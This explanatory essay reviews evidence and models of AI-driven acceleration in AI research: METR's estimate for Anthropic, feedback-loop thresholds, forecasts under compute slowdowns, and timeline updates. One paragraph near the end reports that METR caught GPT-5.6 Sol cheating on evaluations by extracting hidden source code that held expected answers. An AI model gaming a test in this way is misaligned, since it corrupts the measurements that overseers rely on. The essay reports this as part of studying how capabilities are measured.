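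METR then worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, training and compute data, and results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

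METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain. If that share is right, AI use alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. In informal polls, some staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. People can feel much faster at their own tasks while the company speeds up far less, because they still wait for experiments and for one another.

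METR's estimate is the best outside evidence, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought would best support its conclusions, saying it could help competitors. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to a normal pace.

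### The feedback loop

If agents speed up AI research, that research produces better agents, which can speed it up further. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could cause a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

Their basic model has two paths by which better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement. The direct path covers the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones. The other runs through AI capabilities, since better algorithms produce more capable models and those models help with research. Progress accelerates if

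e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1.

Here e₁ is the percentage by which the rate of improvement changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, with AI's contribution to research held fixed. The second path runs through AI capabilities, where e₂ is the response of the rate of improvement to capabilities and e₃ is the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. In older industries e₁ is well below 1 because ideas become harder to find. The path through AI has to make up the difference between e₁ and 1.

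Nobody has measured e₁ and e₂ directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three quantities that are closer to the available data:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1.

The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1. Research effort must then double for every doubling of efficiency to keep the pace steady.

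For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Across past models, the index rose by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. They assume algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as compute, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

With these values, the loop sustains itself only if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

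Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 9% per point.

At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by a factor of about 1.5, but keeping up the pace requires a factor of 2. To reach the 15% threshold, staff would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over those 16 points. Some individuals gave answers that high in the October polls, but they were judging their own speed with a newer model.

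The true figure may be well below 9%. The survey answers are probably too high, and they are about people's own tasks, while research also depends on compute for experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.4, as in the earlier example, making it four times as productive raises research effort only 1.7-fold, or 3.5% per point.

However, the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also think the benefit of each extra point has been rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop has been too weak to sustain itself but that this may change.

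Another way to estimate the second quantity is to use the share of research spending that goes to agents. Cunningham and colleagues use research on trading training compute for inference compute to estimate that one ECI point is worth about as much as 16–35% more agents. If 40% of research spending goes to agents and the laboratory has chosen the cheapest mix, one point raises research effort by 6–12%, which is below the threshold of 15%. To pass it, agents would need just over half of all research spending at the upper end of that range, while no share would be enough at the lower end.

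The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. For example, if a training run consists of two procedures that each use half the compute, agents might be able to improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that procedure's compute use to zero, the run would still need half its original compute, so efficiency could at most double. Agents may also be best at improving things a computer can check, such as a program's speed, in which case they would advance AI more on similar tasks than on others.

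Better models also earn more revenue, which the company can spend on chips, creating a further loop. Cunningham and colleagues say this is obviously happening already, but they leave it out of the calculation, mainly for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

### Cheaper agents and more versatile ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* starts from a weakness in the usual formulas, which imply that enough first-year students could replace an outstanding researcher. It divides research into many tasks and separates progress in "capability", the share of tasks that agents can do at all, from progress in "efficiency", the work they do per unit of compute on those tasks. Writing better code with the same compute therefore counts as efficiency.

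When people have to do the remaining tasks, the most that unlimited agents could achieve is

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) times the research of the human staff alone,

where s is the share of tasks that agents can do and σ is 0.61, the paper's value for substitution between tasks. The table uses its full formula to show how much research a laboratory does, relative to its human staff working alone. The columns give the amount of agents' work relative to that of the staff.

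| Share of tasks agents can do | Equal to staff | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 11 | 68 | 367 |

The first row uses the share of work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic, although a person still supervises that work. At that share, making agents cheaper soon stops helping, because the laboratory still has to wait for people to do the other 74%. In the "Equal to staff" column, agents that can do 90% of tasks are no more useful than agents that can do half, because there is not enough compute to run them on the additional tasks.

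Progress on fixed compute therefore keeps accelerating only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough, meaning that the return the paper calculates for each exceeds 1. The efficiency return is the growth of work per unit of compute divided by the growth of research staff. The paper pools four estimates and assumes that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

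The capability return relies on the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of this growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, the paper estimates that each doubling lets agents take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, so on these estimates efficiency is the tighter limit.

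Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of runaway progress. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

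The capability estimate also assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. That horizon is measured on METR's suite of software and research tasks, and a model may still be unable to choose a promising research direction, even though this may take an experienced person only an hour. The 49% figure leaves out compute for experiments, so it applies only if experiments never become the limiting factor.

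The paper and Cunningham and colleagues address different questions. The 9% estimate measures how much improved models have helped research so far. The returns of 1.07 and 3.45 describe what would happen if past trends continued until agents did almost all the work. Progress could therefore fail Cunningham and colleagues' test today and still pass the paper's.

### What stays scarce

If agents make research labour plentiful, experiments are the most obvious remaining limit. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If labour has a weight of 0.4 and compute for experiments does not grow, 100 times the labour would multiply research effort by 6.3, and 1,000 times would multiply it by 16. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

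Human judgement is also scarce, because people have to decide what the agents should do and whether to believe the results. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. In some of Anthropic's teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. A laboratory can read less, but it then risks building on mistakes.

Agents may also take over some research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

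Juniors made up 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in January 2025 but 9% in June 2026, and the company says it increasingly looks for independence and judgement. The figures cannot show that agents caused the change, because Anthropic was also growing quickly and reorganising. If agents are replacing junior staff, laboratories may later have fewer experienced researchers to supervise the agents.

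Extra labour also cannot shorten a long training run. Suppose a research cycle consists of 60 days of preparation and analysis and a 60-day training run, about as long as DeepSeek's run for V3. If agents make the preparation and analysis ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 120 days to 66. The laboratory could shorten the run by using more chips at once, but it would have to take them from other experiments or from the agents. It could also start several projects in parallel, but none of them could use results from another's run until that run had finished.

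## Forecasting progress if compute grows more slowly

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of AI models both grew at fairly steady exponential rates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

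### Why algorithms would slow down too

The paper describes algorithmic progress as

g_A = θ E^λ A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, g_A is its growth rate, E is experimental compute and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with more experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The formula leaves out researchers because the paper assumes experiments are the bottleneck. This assumption also rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

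Growth rates here are logarithmic, so fourfold growth a year is a rate of ln 4, or about 1.39, and half that rate is twofold growth a year.

When experimental compute grows at a steady rate g_E, the term E^λ raises g_A at the rate λg_E, while A^(−β) lowers it at the rate βg_A. The growth rate of g_A is therefore

λg_E − βg_A.

If algorithms are improving quickly, this is negative and progress slows. If they are improving slowly, it is positive and progress speeds up. In the long run g_A settles where the expression equals zero:

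g_A = (λ/β) g_E.

The paper uses a λ/β of 0.95 for OpenAI. At that value, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.7-fold a year if experimental compute keeps growing fourfold a year, but only 1.9-fold if compute doubles each year.

The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A. The paper estimates that Y is proportional to (AC)^0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, which grows at the rate g_R, then

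g_Y = 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × g_R.

A slowdown in compute therefore reduces progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer new ideas.

### The data and the predicted delays

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute for 2018–2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates of its spending. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. They used METR's figures for time horizons, which doubled about every seven months.

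The forecast also requires the exponent of 0.454 to stay the same as models grow. To check this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, because models in each family share nearly the same algorithms. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little text. But the largest models gained less than the fitted line predicted.

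The paper projects future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at nearly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. A one-week horizon at 50% success arrives two years later than it would if the old trend continued. A one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay is seven years.

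Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, each later doubling adds seven months to the delay. A version of the forecast that allows for diminishing returns in the largest models puts the delay to the one-week horizon at seven years instead of two.

### Adding researchers

An appendix to the paper adds staff, L, to the formula. With a Cobb–Douglas function, in which labour has weight α, long-run algorithmic progress becomes

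g_A = (λ/β) × [(1−α) g_E + α g_L].

This is λ/β times a weighted average of compute growth and labour growth. The paper estimates that halving compute growth would then reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Labour makes so little difference because the paper assumes that OpenAI's staff continue to grow only 1.6-fold a year, which on a log scale is about a third of the rate of fourfold compute growth. The table shows results for other rates of labour growth. It includes two values of α because the appendix gives labour a weight of 0.67, but the spending data in Ho and Whitfill, which it cites, give roughly that weight to compute.

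| Growth of research labour | Cut in horizon growth, α = 0.67 | Cut in horizon growth, α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 50% | 50% |
| 1.6-fold a year | 43% | 47% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 38% | 44% |
| Tenfold a year | 28% | 38% |

The third row is closer to recent growth in total staff at the leading laboratories. Tenfold growth would be possible only with AI agents. The table assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from below 1 to above it.

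### One slowdown under two assumptions

Many forecasters treat algorithmic progress as a separate trend that continues whatever happens to compute. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, the paper's estimate. With the exponent of 0.454, the time horizon doubles every seven months. The next table shows how long the horizon then takes to grow tenfold, for example from 16 hours to 160, or about a month of full-time work.

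| Growth of compute from now on | Algorithms on a separate trend | Algorithms tied to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Twofold a year | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| None | 4.0 years | more than 20 years |

When compute growth slows to twofold a year, the separate-trend forecast leaves algorithmic efficiency growing 3.5-fold and predicts a delay of eight months. In the linked forecast, algorithmic growth also slows, to 1.9-fold, and the delay is almost two years. (The last figure in the table assumes that λ is at least 0.5.)

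The data up to 2025 cannot show which forecast is right, because compute, staff, investment and algorithmic efficiency all grew steadily over those years. A model that makes progress depend on any one of them would fit about as well. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models does not help either, since it shows the effect of compute when algorithms stay the same. The claim that fewer experiments would slow algorithmic progress comes from the paper's assumptions.

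### How the AI Futures Project treats the inputs

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, models how much experimental work a laboratory can do. Its model uses a CES function to combine experimental compute with coding labour from people and AI agents. The default σ is about 0.87, which makes the two inputs weak complements. The model multiplies the amount of experimental work by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. AI systems' taste improves as effective compute grows. Better algorithms increase effective compute, so they can help produce further improvements, a feedback that Whitfill and colleagues exclude.

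AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's median date for AI that could replace a company's best programmers from January 2027 to December 2031. The group's earlier model counted only labour, and adding experimental compute accounted for about one year of the change. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about another year. Most of the rest came from new estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

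The updates in 2026 mostly moved the dates earlier again, for reasons unrelated to compute supply. In April, the forecasters cut their estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

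In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate when such a system will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. The model also began to simulate the training run that turns a better method into a better model, which made very fast progress less likely. But the AI Futures Project had not updated its projections of compute and staff since December 2025, and Halstead expected more investment than those projections implied.

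The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implies. They all now expect AI that can replace every human researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. If they are right, a compute slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay it. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

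### Compute plans for 2026 and beyond

OpenAI's plans have grown since the paper appeared. The company reached its target of 10 gigawatts of American capacity years before the 2029 deadline, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. That total includes capacity under contract, 3 gigawatts of which OpenAI had added in the previous 90 days. OpenAI then leased a site in Ohio for another 10-gigawatt data centre, and in November it arranged to use 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

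Even plans this large may not sustain the old growth rate. The power used by OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI signs $12.9 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras* (2026) cites a commitment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to spend $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts. If power use kept tripling each year, it would reach 30 gigawatts in mid-2028, close to the date when growth slows in the paper's projection. Another 10 gigawatts would extend the trend by only three months. More efficient chips would let compute grow faster than power use.

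OpenAI's reported target of spending roughly $600 billion through 2030 suggests a similar slowdown. If that total includes the $50 billion expected for 2026, spending would have to grow only about 45% a year from 2027 to meet it. Even if each dollar bought 40% more compute every year, compute would only about double each year, as in the example above. The target predates the Ohio lease, so OpenAI may have raised it since.

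Anthropic's existing commitments also imply slower compute growth than in the past year, but they are only a minimum, and the company has been buying a lot of capacity at short notice.

Power supply could limit these plans. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paused a British project because of high energy costs. The Ohio site depends on a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. OpenAI has promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it owns and operates (EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026)). Energy is only a few per cent of the cost of developing a model, so a laboratory could afford much more expensive electricity. A delay in building a power plant or connecting it to the data centre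 would do more damage, because expensive chips would stand idle.

A shortage of memory chips could also limit compute growth. An AI processor needs fast memory beside it to hold the model's parameters and supply them during calculations. If memory production grows more slowly than processor production, laboratories cannot use all the extra processors.

### What recent time horizons add

Measurements since 2025 do not fit strict proportionality well. METR's time-horizon chart now shows a doubling time of about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Under strict proportionality, a change from seven months to four would require compute growth to have risen from fourfold to about elevenfold a year, but OpenAI's whole fleet of chips grew only about fourfold in 2025.

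Kokotajlo attributes much of the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which companies began to scale up rapidly in 2024. In December 2025 he expected the pace to fall back once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute. AI agents are another possible explanation, and METR found that faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report. These results show that progress can speed up without faster compute growth, but not that it would keep its pace if compute growth slowed.

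Recent time horizons are also hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

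METR's November update added much longer tasks and more tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that these benchmarks overstate what models can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A forecast of METR's time horizon therefore may not predict when AI can carry out a month-long research project.

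### Less spending or fewer chips

The effect of a compute slowdown also depends on its cause. Suppose a laboratory planned to spend $20 billion on compute and $15 billion on staff, then decides that compute is no longer worth so much and moves $5 billion to staff. It has a quarter less compute than planned and, at the same pay, a third more people. In the formula with labour, the extra people eventually make up for about half of the lost effective compute if α is 0.67, and a fifth if it is 0.33. The laboratory could also spend the money on data.

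A chip shortage may not free any money for other spending. Suppose a laboratory planned to spend $20 billion on chips. If it can get only three quarters of the chips it wanted and their price rises by a third, it still spends $20 billion. If long-term contracts kept prices fixed, it would have some money left over, but every laboratory short of chips would then be trying to hire the same researchers.

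If compute grows more slowly because labs cannot finance it, they may not have more money to spend on salaries. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* describes how OpenAI tried to build its own sites in 2025 but could not borrow on competitive terms. Lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion of losses on the first phase of a data centre in Ohio, which reassures lenders that the site will keep its value if OpenAI leaves. Lenders can take over a building or lease it to someone else. They would have no such security on a loan for salaries, so they would be unlikely to lend OpenAI the same amount.

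### Lags, reallocation and savings

The paper's forecast applies the long-run growth rates immediately, but algorithmic progress would slow gradually. If λ is 1, half of any gap between the current and long-run rates of algorithmic progress closes in about six months when compute grows fourfold a year, and in about a year when it grows twofold. Including this gradual slowdown in the earlier example cuts the delay from 1.9 years to about 1.5. Models already in development would also continue to appear after chip deliveries slowed. Some forecasts, such as *GATE* (2025), include lags of this kind by making it costly to expand computing capacity quickly.

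A laboratory could also move chips from serving customers to research. If OpenAI raised research's share of its compute from half to three quarters, its research compute would grow 1.5-fold, about as much as it would in seven months if compute doubled every year. This would work only once, and it would reduce the revenue that pays for new chips. Anthropic has less room to do this because it already uses most of its compute for research.

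Laboratories could also change how they split compute between experiments and training. Whitfill and colleagues assume this split stays constant and, in one appendix, that training takes a tenth of research compute. By their formula, doubling training's share would raise effective compute about 1.8-fold, after allowing for the algorithmic progress lost through fewer experiments. That would offset about five months of the slower growth in the example, but the laboratory would have done less testing before committing to a much larger run.

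A more basic objection is that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* mentions such savings as one way around fixed compute. If A^κE replaces E in the formula to allow for them, the long-run result becomes

g_A = λ/(β − λκ) × g_E.

Algorithms improve faster, but their rate of improvement is still proportional to compute growth. A value of λ/β estimated from past growth rates already includes these savings. Proportionality fails only if λκ is at least β, in which case algorithms can keep improving at a steady or rising rate without compute growth.

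Scarcity might also lead researchers to look for compute savings they would otherwise have ignored. The AI Futures Project says its model leaves out a shift towards research that needs less compute, which could speed up progress once AI labour is plentiful. The savings would have to be very large to cancel the slowdown in the example, because each year leaves effective compute a further 3.7 times lower than it would have been. Even a threefold advantage like DeepSeek's, part of which came from the leaders' discoveries, would not make up for one year of the slowdown.
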